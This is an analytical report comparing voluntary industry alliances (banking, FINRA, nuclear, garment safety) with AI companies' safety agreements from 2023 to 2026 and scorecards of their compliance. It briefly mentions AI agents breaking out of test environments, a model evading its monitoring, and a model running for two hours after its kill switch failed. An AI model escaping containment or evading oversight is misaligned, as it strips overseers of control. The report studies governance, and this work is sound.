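Donald Trump's victory in the US presidential election of November 2024 made membership riskier. Reuters reported in *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) that some American lawmakers alleged the alliance breached antitrust law. A bank with many American clients, or with a large business lending to oil companies, had far more to lose by staying than a bank that mostly lent to European households. Large American banks left first, followed by Canadian ones, and major British members also left. Each departure made the next one easier, because a bank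 that left alongside others attracted less attention and the remaining members had less protection in numbers.

In August 2025 the alliance asked its remaining members to vote on replacing membership with a set of guidelines. They agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October. ESG Dive (2025) noted that a similar alliance of asset managers had suspended its activities earlier that year, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left.

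The alliance couldn't take anything valuable away from a bank that left, so its members stayed only while membership suited them. Its collapse shows how quickly an alliance can fall apart when outside pressure makes membership a burden and members lose nothing by leaving. It doesn't prove that the banks had been insincere in 2021, or that they all abandoned their own climate targets when they left.

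### How FINRA polices American stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers have little choice about taking part, although the arrangement is sometimes described as self-regulation. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress created a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and left the stock exchanges to govern themselves under its supervision. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, which led to FINRA's predecessor.

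William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the exchanges would take the lead and "Government would keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", according to an essay on FINRA from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Congress wanted the exchanges and brokers to police themselves better than they did, and in 1975 it gave the SEC much more power over their rules and punishments.

FINRA oversees more than 3,200 brokerage firms and 630,000 individuals. It writes rules, examines firms, investigates suspected violations and imposes fines. It can also expel a firm, which may put it out of business, because most brokers can't operate without membership. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The industry pays for FINRA, but the 12 public members of its board outnumber the 10 from the industry (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). The SEC can add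 to FINRA's rules or delete them.

FINRA has no single target or date by which to judge it. Its size shows how far its authority extends, but not how well it protects investors. Its total fines wouldn't help much either, because a rise could mean that brokers were behaving worse or that FINRA was catching more misconduct.

Some critics consider FINRA an unaccountable private body with powers that belong to the government. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) summarizes this criticism before defending the model for AI. A related concern arose in a case brought by the broker Alpine Securities, in which a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast-track procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Cato essay argues that closer government supervision makes a private regulator slower and more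 bureaucratic, but that too little may make it unconstitutional.

Others worry that private regulators are too weak. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that these regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. One of the worst failures of financial self-policing happened outside FINRA, in a voluntary programme the SEC began in 2004 that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices.

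### Why people cite FINRA as a model for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modeled on FINRA that would test frontier models before release. Developers would pay for it, the government would supervise it, and independent experts would hold most of its board seats. Companies would submit their models voluntarily at first, but testing could later become compulsory. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised the idea, although Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. Thomas writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also helped develop a plan for such a regulator.

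Much of FINRA's appeal as a model is that an industry-funded body could pay higher salaries and update its rules faster than a government agency. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which Congress won't pay a civil servant. He expects some developers to support strict enforcement out of self-interest, because they gain when a rule costs their rivals more than it costs them. In his design, the government could write a rule itself if the private body failed to produce an adequate one by a deadline.

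The Cato essay proposes several smaller bodies instead, each specializing in one danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and answering to a government agency that already works on it. The government would either make any decision to punish a company or block a release itself, or review the decision before it took effect.

Both proposals depend on Congress. Thomas suggests that companies could begin with a voluntary version, but he considers a law essential for compulsory membership, binding rules and an exemption from antitrust law. Without such a law, an AI body could copy FINRA's board and funding but not its power to make members obey. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have this weakness if it opened before Congress passed one.

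### What the stronger alliances had in common

| Alliance | Objective and date | Who checked | Cost of a breach | Members' interests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | High standards, no end date | Inspectors every two years, many from other plants | Peer pressure, higher premiums, action by the NRC | Closely aligned | Reactors' running time rose from about 60% to over 90% |
| Bangladesh Accord | Safe factories, initially by 2018 | The Accord's inspectors | Arbitration for brands, lost orders for factories | Brands aligned, factory owners less so | 74% of known hazards repaired by 2018 |
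| Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety | Safe factories by 2018 | The Alliance's inspectors | Lost orders for factories | As in the Accord | About half of factories repaired by 2018 |
| European car makers | 140 g/km by 2008 | The European Commission, every year | None for an individual company | Harder for makers of large cars | Target missed, law adopted in 2009 |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Net zero by 2050 | Mainly the banks themselves | None | Diverged sharply after 2024 | Closed in 2025 |
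| FINRA | Continuous obedience to its rules | FINRA's examiners, with the SEC above them | Fines, expulsion | Varied, but firms can't easily leave | Over 3,200 firms covered, effect on investors unclear |

INPO, the Accord and FINRA all inspect individual companies or factories repeatedly, and one that fails can lose something it needs, such as insurance, customers or the right to do business. The car makers had good measurements but no penalties for individual companies. The banks had no common targets and no penalties.

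Numerical targets and deadlines seem to matter less than expected. INPO began without either, and the car makers failed despite having both. Regular inspections can serve much the same purpose as a deadline, because a company can fail each one. INPO has since set a goal, under a plan that runs to 2030, of halving the number of significant equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level, and it admits that this is proving difficult.

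Each of the three also has an outside power behind it. The NRC backs INPO, the SEC backs FINRA, and unions that can go to arbitration back the Accord. The oil spill commission considered government oversight indispensable and cited coal ash as an example. When political opposition blocked regulation of this toxic waste, American power companies adopted a voluntary plan for managing it, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

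The commission also insisted that any safety body for the oil industry should be separate from the industry's main lobbying group, which had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. INPO likewise stays out of campaigns to promote nuclear power, because it thinks joining them would damage its credibility.

### What five chosen cases cannot prove

The car makers' failure shows that a numerical target, a deadline and a yearly check are not always enough. INPO's record suggests that an alliance can do well without a numerical target or a deadline. But five cases can't establish which conditions cause success, or how often alliances with those conditions succeed.

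One problem is that the conditions tend to occur together. An outside check, a penalty for individual members and a powerful backer can be present or absent in eight combinations, but these cases cover only three. INPO, the Accord and FINRA have all three conditions, the car makers had a check and a backer but no individual penalty, and the banks had none. Nobody can tell from these cases whether, say, a strict penalty would work without a government or union behind it.

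The choice of cases is also biased, because researchers write books about alliances that worked or failed spectacularly. For example, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power, two industries where it describes alliances as key to improving safety. These lessons can help people design an AI alliance, but they can't show how many alliances with similar rules achieved nothing and were forgotten.

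Selection bias is a problem here too, because the fear that followed Three Mile Island or Rana Plaza may have made companies both safer and more willing to accept strict rules. The same rules might have less effect in an industry whose members don't feel threatened.

### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI has some of the advantages INPO started with. It has so few leading developers that their chief executives could easily meet in one room to hear one another's grades. INPO spends about $110 million a year and has about 375 staff, including people on loan. The Frontier Model Forum's budget is tiny by comparison, but its members could afford to match INPO's.

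Each AI developer's fortunes may also depend to some extent on how safely the others operate. Trout expects a severe AI accident to hurt the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, and argues that developers will therefore have to police one another. But no AI accident has yet had that effect. The incidents in 2026, when AI agents broke out of test environments, alarmed executives and officials but did not give every developer the kind of financial shock that Three Mile Island gave the nuclear industry.

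Competition is a more serious difference between nuclear operators and AI companies. A nuclear engineer who inspected another company's plant seldom learned anything that would help take its customers, but an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's unreleased models might learn a great deal that would. The oil spill commission raised the same problem for drilling companies, which use more varied technology than nuclear operators and guard it more closely. Permanent inspectors with no ties to a rival would reduce the risk, though they might know less about the latest methods.

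AI also has no equivalent of NEIL. Trout writes that existing insurance leaves the economy largely uninsured against catastrophes caused by advanced AI, and that even the largest companies in any industry can buy only about $20 billion of cover. He suggests making insurance for such catastrophes compulsory. If the developers owned the insurer, each would have a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety.

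AI also has no equivalent of the NRC, which must license every American reactor. The US government can still stop a model, though. Thomas reports that in 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic disable Claude Fable 5, then lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. Such interventions may frighten developers, but they support an alliance's rules less than a permanent regulator would, because companies can't predict which breaches will provoke them.

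An AI alliance would also struggle to reach everyone who matters. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that self-regulation can't bind a company that refuses to join, or people who run or modify openly available models on their own machines. It rates self-regulation the weakest of four ways to govern AI, but it defines self-regulation as having no independent body to certify members. An alliance with accredited outside auditors might therefore do better. In July 2026 xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum. INPO's trouble with start-ups suggests that full membership can be hard to maintain even in an industry that has had it for decades.

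The banks' experience is a warning to AI companies about antitrust law, because accusations of collusion can burden an alliance's members before any court has ruled on them. Political support can also end after an election, so an alliance that relies on one administration's support may not outlast that administration.

The Accord may be the most practical model for developers that don't want to wait for Congress, since a contract made it binding. AI companies could sign a similar contract that let an outside body inspect them and take them to arbitration if they broke their promises, as long as the terms complied with antitrust law. They would need a counterpart to the garment unions, which represented people in danger and had their own reasons to enforce the agreement. Large customers might play that role for failures that would hurt their businesses, but they have less reason to act for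 the wider public.

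## What the AI agreements say about dates, measures, checks and penalties

Unlike the Bangladesh Accord, none of the joint safety agreements that AI companies have signed since 2023 lets anyone take a company to arbitration. The agreements otherwise differ more than their similar titles suggest. The six questions about the Frontier Model Forum's advisory board apply to all of them: who has to act, what they will do, by when, how outsiders can measure it, who checks, and what happens to a company that fails.

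### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made these commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple later became the sixteenth. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* gives biology, hacking and self-replication as examples. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, help people recognize AI-generated images and sound, and report publicly on what their models can and can't do.

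Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* quotes officials as writing that the companies had chosen to undertake these commitments "immediately". For a promise to test models, that is nearly as good as a deadline, because the company either keeps or breaks the promise with each release. It is much less useful for a promise to develop a way of marking AI-generated images, because a company can start at once and never finish.

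The promises about particular models also applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time. The companies didn't make clear whether that threshold would rise as models improved. If it does, a company whose new model is almost as capable as a rival's could argue that the promises don't require it to test that model.

The companies named no one to check their compliance and accepted no penalty for breaking the commitments. They said they intended the commitments to last until laws on the same subjects took effect, so there was no fixed end date. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep the promises they had made to President Biden. Only a handful commented, according to its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection said its commitments still stood, while Anthropic and Microsoft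 declined to comment. Not answering didn't breach the commitments, but it meant that outsiders could learn little by asking.

### The deadline set at Seoul

The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The signatories included xAI and China's Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Neither company had signed the White House commitments.

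Each framework had to state the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and what the company would do if a model reached it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is the kind of if-then commitment that Karnofsky recommends, and it is probably the most demanding promise in any of the joint agreements.

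But the companies chose their own thresholds and didn't promise to keep them, so a company whose model is about to cross its threshold can raise it. Outside checks were also optional, because the signatories agreed only to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing their models. They could also withhold sensitive commercial information, and they accepted no penalty for missing the deadline.

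Even so, the deadline was useful, because on the day the Paris summit opened, anyone could check online which companies had published a framework. Judging whether a framework contains real limits takes much more expertise, and researchers who grade the companies have had to supply it.

### The White House Accord as its signatories wrote it

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 fills one page, with the signatures on a second. In it, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI described four layers of protection. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the wording, which comes down to this:

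1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers want) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are supposed to stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
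4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories wrote that companies "should" do these things, as Eastland (2026) pointed out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. That sounds more like advice than a promise. But in the firmer closing lines, they wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. Read as a whole, the Accord is a promise, though it is harder to work out what would break it.

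Most of that difficulty comes from the words "as intended". The external auditor has to assess whether a company's controls are operating as intended, and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a developer installs a filter that it expects to catch 60% of requests for help with chemical weapons. If it does, the auditor can truthfully report that the filter is operating as intended, even though 40% of those requests get through. The chemical industry's outside certificates had a similar weakness.

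The signatories also didn't define a frontier model or what makes a control "robust". According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, they left out auditors' qualifications, any standard of independence, testing methods and any duty to publish the results. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies need not use the same auditor or method, so clean reports on two companies may mean quite different things.

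The signatories also didn't specify what a board committee must do when it learns of a problem. For example, an auditor might find that a model can evade its monitoring, and the committee might order a repair. The Accord sets no time limit for repairs and doesn't make release wait for them, so the company could sell the model before fixing it. If the company kept the auditor's report private, its customers wouldn't know about the flaw.

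The Accord originally had no dates, and it still has no penalties and no government agency to supervise it. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models would be a natural candidate, but an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says it has no permanent leader and a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

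### What the companies owe by the end of January 2027

On 3 December 2026, nine weeks after the signing, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and set dates. The White House now lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the signatory. The Standard carries Reuters' summary of the White House statement in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes more of the sentence about technical controls in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

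| Due date | What the companies are to do | Wording | What still has no measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | "Agreed" | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "Agreed" | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, whether anyone publishes the findings |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor models' alignment | "Agreed" | When the controls must be running, and how well they must work |
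| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | "Committed" | How high the minimum is, and whether it is the same for all six |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | "Will aim" | What counts as compliance |

The White House used the words "committed" and "will aim", and it also used "agreed" for the roadmap. Reuters used "agreed" for the internal team and the auditor. It is odd that the weakest verb, "will aim", applies to the board meeting, since a board committee can meet much more easily than the companies can write the standards they "committed" to.

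The dates are also in an awkward order. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards that the auditors will apply are due. An auditor hired early could help write the standards, but would then be checking a system it had helped design. The board committees may also have little to review, because their compliance reviews are due on the same day as the standards. The technical controls, which are the purpose of the arrangement, have no deadline. By 31 December the companies need only announce when they plan to have them.

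Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit independent evaluators before they signed the Accord, so meeting the deadline for hiring an auditor takes little extra effort from them. Meeting it would reveal more about a signatory that had no such arrangement.

Still, these dates make the Accord much easier to check. In early January, outsiders will be able to see whether each of the six companies has published its roadmap, and they can ask each one to name its auditor. A refusal would be some evidence, even though the companies haven't promised to answer. The dates do not change the Accord's legal standing, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still calls it nonbinding.

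### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November 2026, a different group of companies signed a joint text with several governments. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published the full text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

It is unclear even who has to act, because the published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch page lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Canada's announcement left out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but included a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil-society groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine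 karşı ortak adım* (2026), a Turkish report. New signatories can still join, which may explain some of the difference.

The absentees matter at least as much. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names the United States, China, Google and Meta as absent. Nvidia and xAI are on neither list. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent joined the talks remotely, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, but his government didn't sign. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta have promised an external auditor under the Accord but none of the measures in the Paris text, and Microsoft has done the reverse.

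The Paris Call covers more than the Accord. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment is substantial, but the signatories set no standard for how quickly a shutdown must work or how often a company must test it. Fladgate describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours, until engineers stopped it by hand. A company with a switch like that could still claim to have met the commitment.

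The drafters hedged the commitment to outside checks twice in one sentence. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that admits no outside evaluators today could plausibly say that excluding them is its existing practice.

Elsewhere, in much stronger language, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, under those authorities' oversight and with competent third-party evaluation. This could become the most useful sentence in any of the agreements if governments wrote such standards. It has little effect on American developers yet, because their government has neither signed the text nor set such standards.

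The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardized format and to create a public repository for them. They have no deadline for doing so, and the text doesn't specify who decides which findings are sensitive. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The only commitment on sharing warnings about serious incidents is to recognize the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

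The Paris Call sets no penalties and no timetable, although its signatories wrote of the urgency of "tangible and immediate results".

The Dumfries House Principles are newer still and date from 4 December 2026. They share their name with the Scottish house where King Charles gathered the leaders of frontier AI companies in September and urged them to establish controls.

| Question | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
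|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act? | 16 companies, after two later rounds of signing | 16 companies at the outset | Six companies | Nine or ten companies, plus governments |
| What will they do? | Test models, protect them, share information, report on them | Publish a safety framework, and hold back models whose risks they can't reduce | Set up controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | Disclose risks, keep shutdown mechanisms, publish findings |
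| By when? | "Immediately", with no end dates | February 2025 for the frameworks | No dates at first, then 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No dates |
| Measured how? | No common measure | Whether a framework exists, with thresholds that each company sets | Whether the team, auditor and roadmap exist, with no measure of how well the controls work | A standard format that nobody has yet written |
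| Checked by whom? | Nobody in particular | Outsiders, if the company wants them | An auditor that the company chooses | Independent evaluators, "as appropriate" |
| With what consequence? | None | None | None | None |

### Is the Accord a start?

Critics of the Accord mostly object to how much it leaves to the companies. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues that developers can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The last part matches Trump's own statement that AI companies should police themselves.

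Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* complains instead that the commitments go little further than what frontier developers had already promised. If that's right, a company could keep its word under the Accord without changing much. The newsletter is more interested in the promise to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. Rivals that coordinate may break antitrust law, and a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The newsletter suggests that if the Accord worked as the antitrust waiver Dario Amodei had asked for, that might be its most important feature.

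That seems a lot to expect of a document with no legal force. A president's signature might discourage federal officials from objecting to such meetings, but it wouldn't stop a private plaintiff from suing.

The signatories describe the Accord as a first step. Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). He presented it as a way to give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended. Google's Sundar Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential". The signatories also wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

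This argument has some merit. Meta had been the most reluctant of the large developers to endorse a slowdown, and it would have been harder to persuade Meta to promise outside audits in a stricter text. Eastland adds that the Trump administration also had to change its position. Its officials had distrusted the groups best placed to evaluate frontier models, partly because of those groups' ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favor slowing AI development. The Accord made outside evaluation respectable in Washington. The dates of 3 December also count in the signatories' favor, because a company that wanted only publicity would have preferred not to have them.

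But people said much the same about the first White House commitments. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety hoped that those commitments would help lead to something binding. More than three years later, many of the same companies had signed another voluntary text with no penalties and had again put off the question of legislation.

The signatories could make their reply much more convincing by setting a date for the next version. They agreed to meet regularly but didn't say how often, and none of the new deadlines is for publishing an audit, defining an independent auditor or adopting standards common to all six. A government report might provide an occasion for it. Trump announced the administration's Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive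 Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due about 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could fill several of the Accord's gaps, with the proposed name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李, it would accredit auditors, write rules for reporting incidents and support third-party tests before a model's release. It would also develop the standards and benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation, so it would have to define "frontier model".

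The planners haven't decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's testing centre already does some of this work, but members of the planning group doubt that the centre has the resources to keep up with increasingly complex models. Some want to add evaluations to the centre's, but nobody has yet worked out how SAFA and the centre would divide the work.

Membership is just as unsettled. The planners expect to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations, though their models could fall under SAFA's standards later if they became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear the standards will become a barrier to smaller competitors, especially those that release their models openly.

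The names under discussion for chief executive, chair and science adviser suggest that the founders want political cover from both parties. They include:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor
- Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the evaluator METR, as a possible science adviser
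- Paul Christiano, who advises the Commerce Department's testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, also as a possible science adviser

By late September, the planners hadn't yet approached some of these people, and some may no longer be under consideration. Christiano's seat on the foundation's board would be an obvious conflict of interest if SAFA had to judge one of OpenAI's models.

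The Information, the main source for the plan, reported that the founders hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No reliable news report had confirmed a launch by early December 2026, though some machine-written web pages describe SAFA as already operating. It is therefore best to treat SAFA as a proposal whose target date hasn't yet passed.

The Accord's six signatories must hire their auditors by 31 December, and SAFA could hardly have accredited any by then. Unless the companies later switch to accredited auditors, or SAFA approves the ones they already have, auditors chosen by each company's own standards will do the first audits. Three of the signatories (Meta, Nvidia and xAI) aren't among SAFA's founders and might not recognize its accreditation.

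### The same questions put to laws and a European code

Several governments have turned parts of these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

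New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines for a first violation run up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

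Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Meta declined. But the EU's AI Act binds every company that offers such models in Europe, and following the code is a recognized way to comply with it. Signatories that build the most capable models have to send the European Commission their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

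These legal requirements are far ahead of the voluntary agreements on dates and penalties. An official can establish that a company has missed a legal deadline, such as one of 72 hours, without the company's agreement. The gap is much narrower on measures. A developer that writes a lax framework and follows it has complied with that part of California's law, much as a company with weak controls can pass an audit under the Accord. European officials have more scope to object because they can judge whether a framework is adequate. A threshold in computing operations is definite, unlike the Accord's undefined term "frontier models", but a developer that trains more efficiently could build a dangerous model without reaching it.

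The Accord is ahead of the American states on outside audits. Its signatories have agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, while California doesn't require audits and Illinois won't until 2028. If the signatories follow through, state officials will have more than a year of experience to draw on before the first compulsory audits, though they will learn much less if the companies don't share the results.

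A federal law could go further than any of these. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that Congress has three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI: a draft called the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None would override stronger state laws.

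## Scorecards of AI companies' compliance

None of the joint AI agreements requires anyone to report publicly whether the signatories have kept their commitments. Academics and non-profit groups have tried to find out, mostly by grading what the companies publish.

### Grading the 2023 White House commitments

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani made the most thorough check of the 2023 promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they graded all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024. A company earned a point only if the researchers found documents that clearly showed it had done what the indicator described.

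Turning the promises into indicators took much interpretation. In the seventh commitment, the companies agreed "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with misuse), advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. The researchers made each of these an indicator and set criteria for meeting it. For "empower", a company had to name a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Amazon failed because it described training its employees in fairness and privacy but gave no sign that such a team had any power. Only Google and Inflection passed, by building safety assessments into the launch process and authorizing their teams to block malicious users.

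The commitment to protect children was even harder to define. Meta earned the point by working with two child-protection organizations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company also did something that undermined it, and they doubted whether promises this broad mean much.

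Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so this is less reassuring than it sounds. All four researchers then discussed the 117 disagreements and settled on a final score for each.

The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. All the companies had described what their models can do, which also helps market them, but none had done enough to help citizens understand the technology.

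Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 23%, because one of their tables awards Palantir full marks where the text awards it none. Either figure is the lowest for any of the eight commitments.)

That result probably makes the companies' security look worse than it was. Setting aside Palantir's disputed score, only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme for catching insiders who might steal weights. Google and Apple probably have such programmes too, because they have so many trade secrets to guard, and they have good reason not to describe them in public. Some of the other signatories barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

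Those companies still got zero for weight security, whereas companies with no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking, a way of labelling AI-generated content. The 92% average for watermarking therefore overstates the signatories' compliance. Among the eight that made such models, the average was 84%.

### Did the Frontier Model Forum make its members better?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten signatories.

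A little of this gap comes from the scoring, because Wang and colleagues awarded some information-sharing points based on Forum membership. Without the two affected indicators, the gap shrinks from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

Selection bias probably explains much more of it. A company that meets the Forum's conditions for joining, such as publishing guidelines on frontier risks, would do well on many of the indicators even before it joined. Amazon and Meta had been members for only seven months when the researchers stopped collecting evidence, so they may have done much of the work behind their scores before joining.

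The members all build general-purpose models at or near the frontier, and the White House commitments are mostly about testing, protecting and describing such models, so companies that mainly sell chips or office software had less to report. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since Apple came last and Nvidia scored only 50%.

The best evidence in the Forum's favor is the 37% score of Inflection, which signed the commitments on the same day as the six members but didn't join the Forum. This evidence is weak because Inflection was also far smaller than most of those members. A better test would score Amazon and Meta before and after they joined in May 2024, and compare the change in their scores with the change at Nvidia and IBM over the same months. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so their data can't be used for this test.

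Forum membership was a good guide to which companies disclosed the most, but there is little reason to think it caused the disclosure. Even so, outsiders could learn more about a company from its Forum membership than they could from membership of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in that programme's early years.

Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future commitments:

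- **Precision.** A commitment should state its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had reached it.
- **Targeting.** It should suit the company, or the company's place in the supply chain, so that nobody asks a firm without models to guard its model weights.
- **Public verification.** Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each promise and what they would have done without it.

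The White House Accord of 2026 follows little of this advice, although its six signatories are more alike than the 16 were.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had until 10 February 2025 to publish a safety framework. Late signatories brought their number from 16 to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the frameworks published as of early 2025.

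| What the company had published | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | 10 |
| A draft | xAI | 1 |
| A related document | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) | 2 |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 7 |

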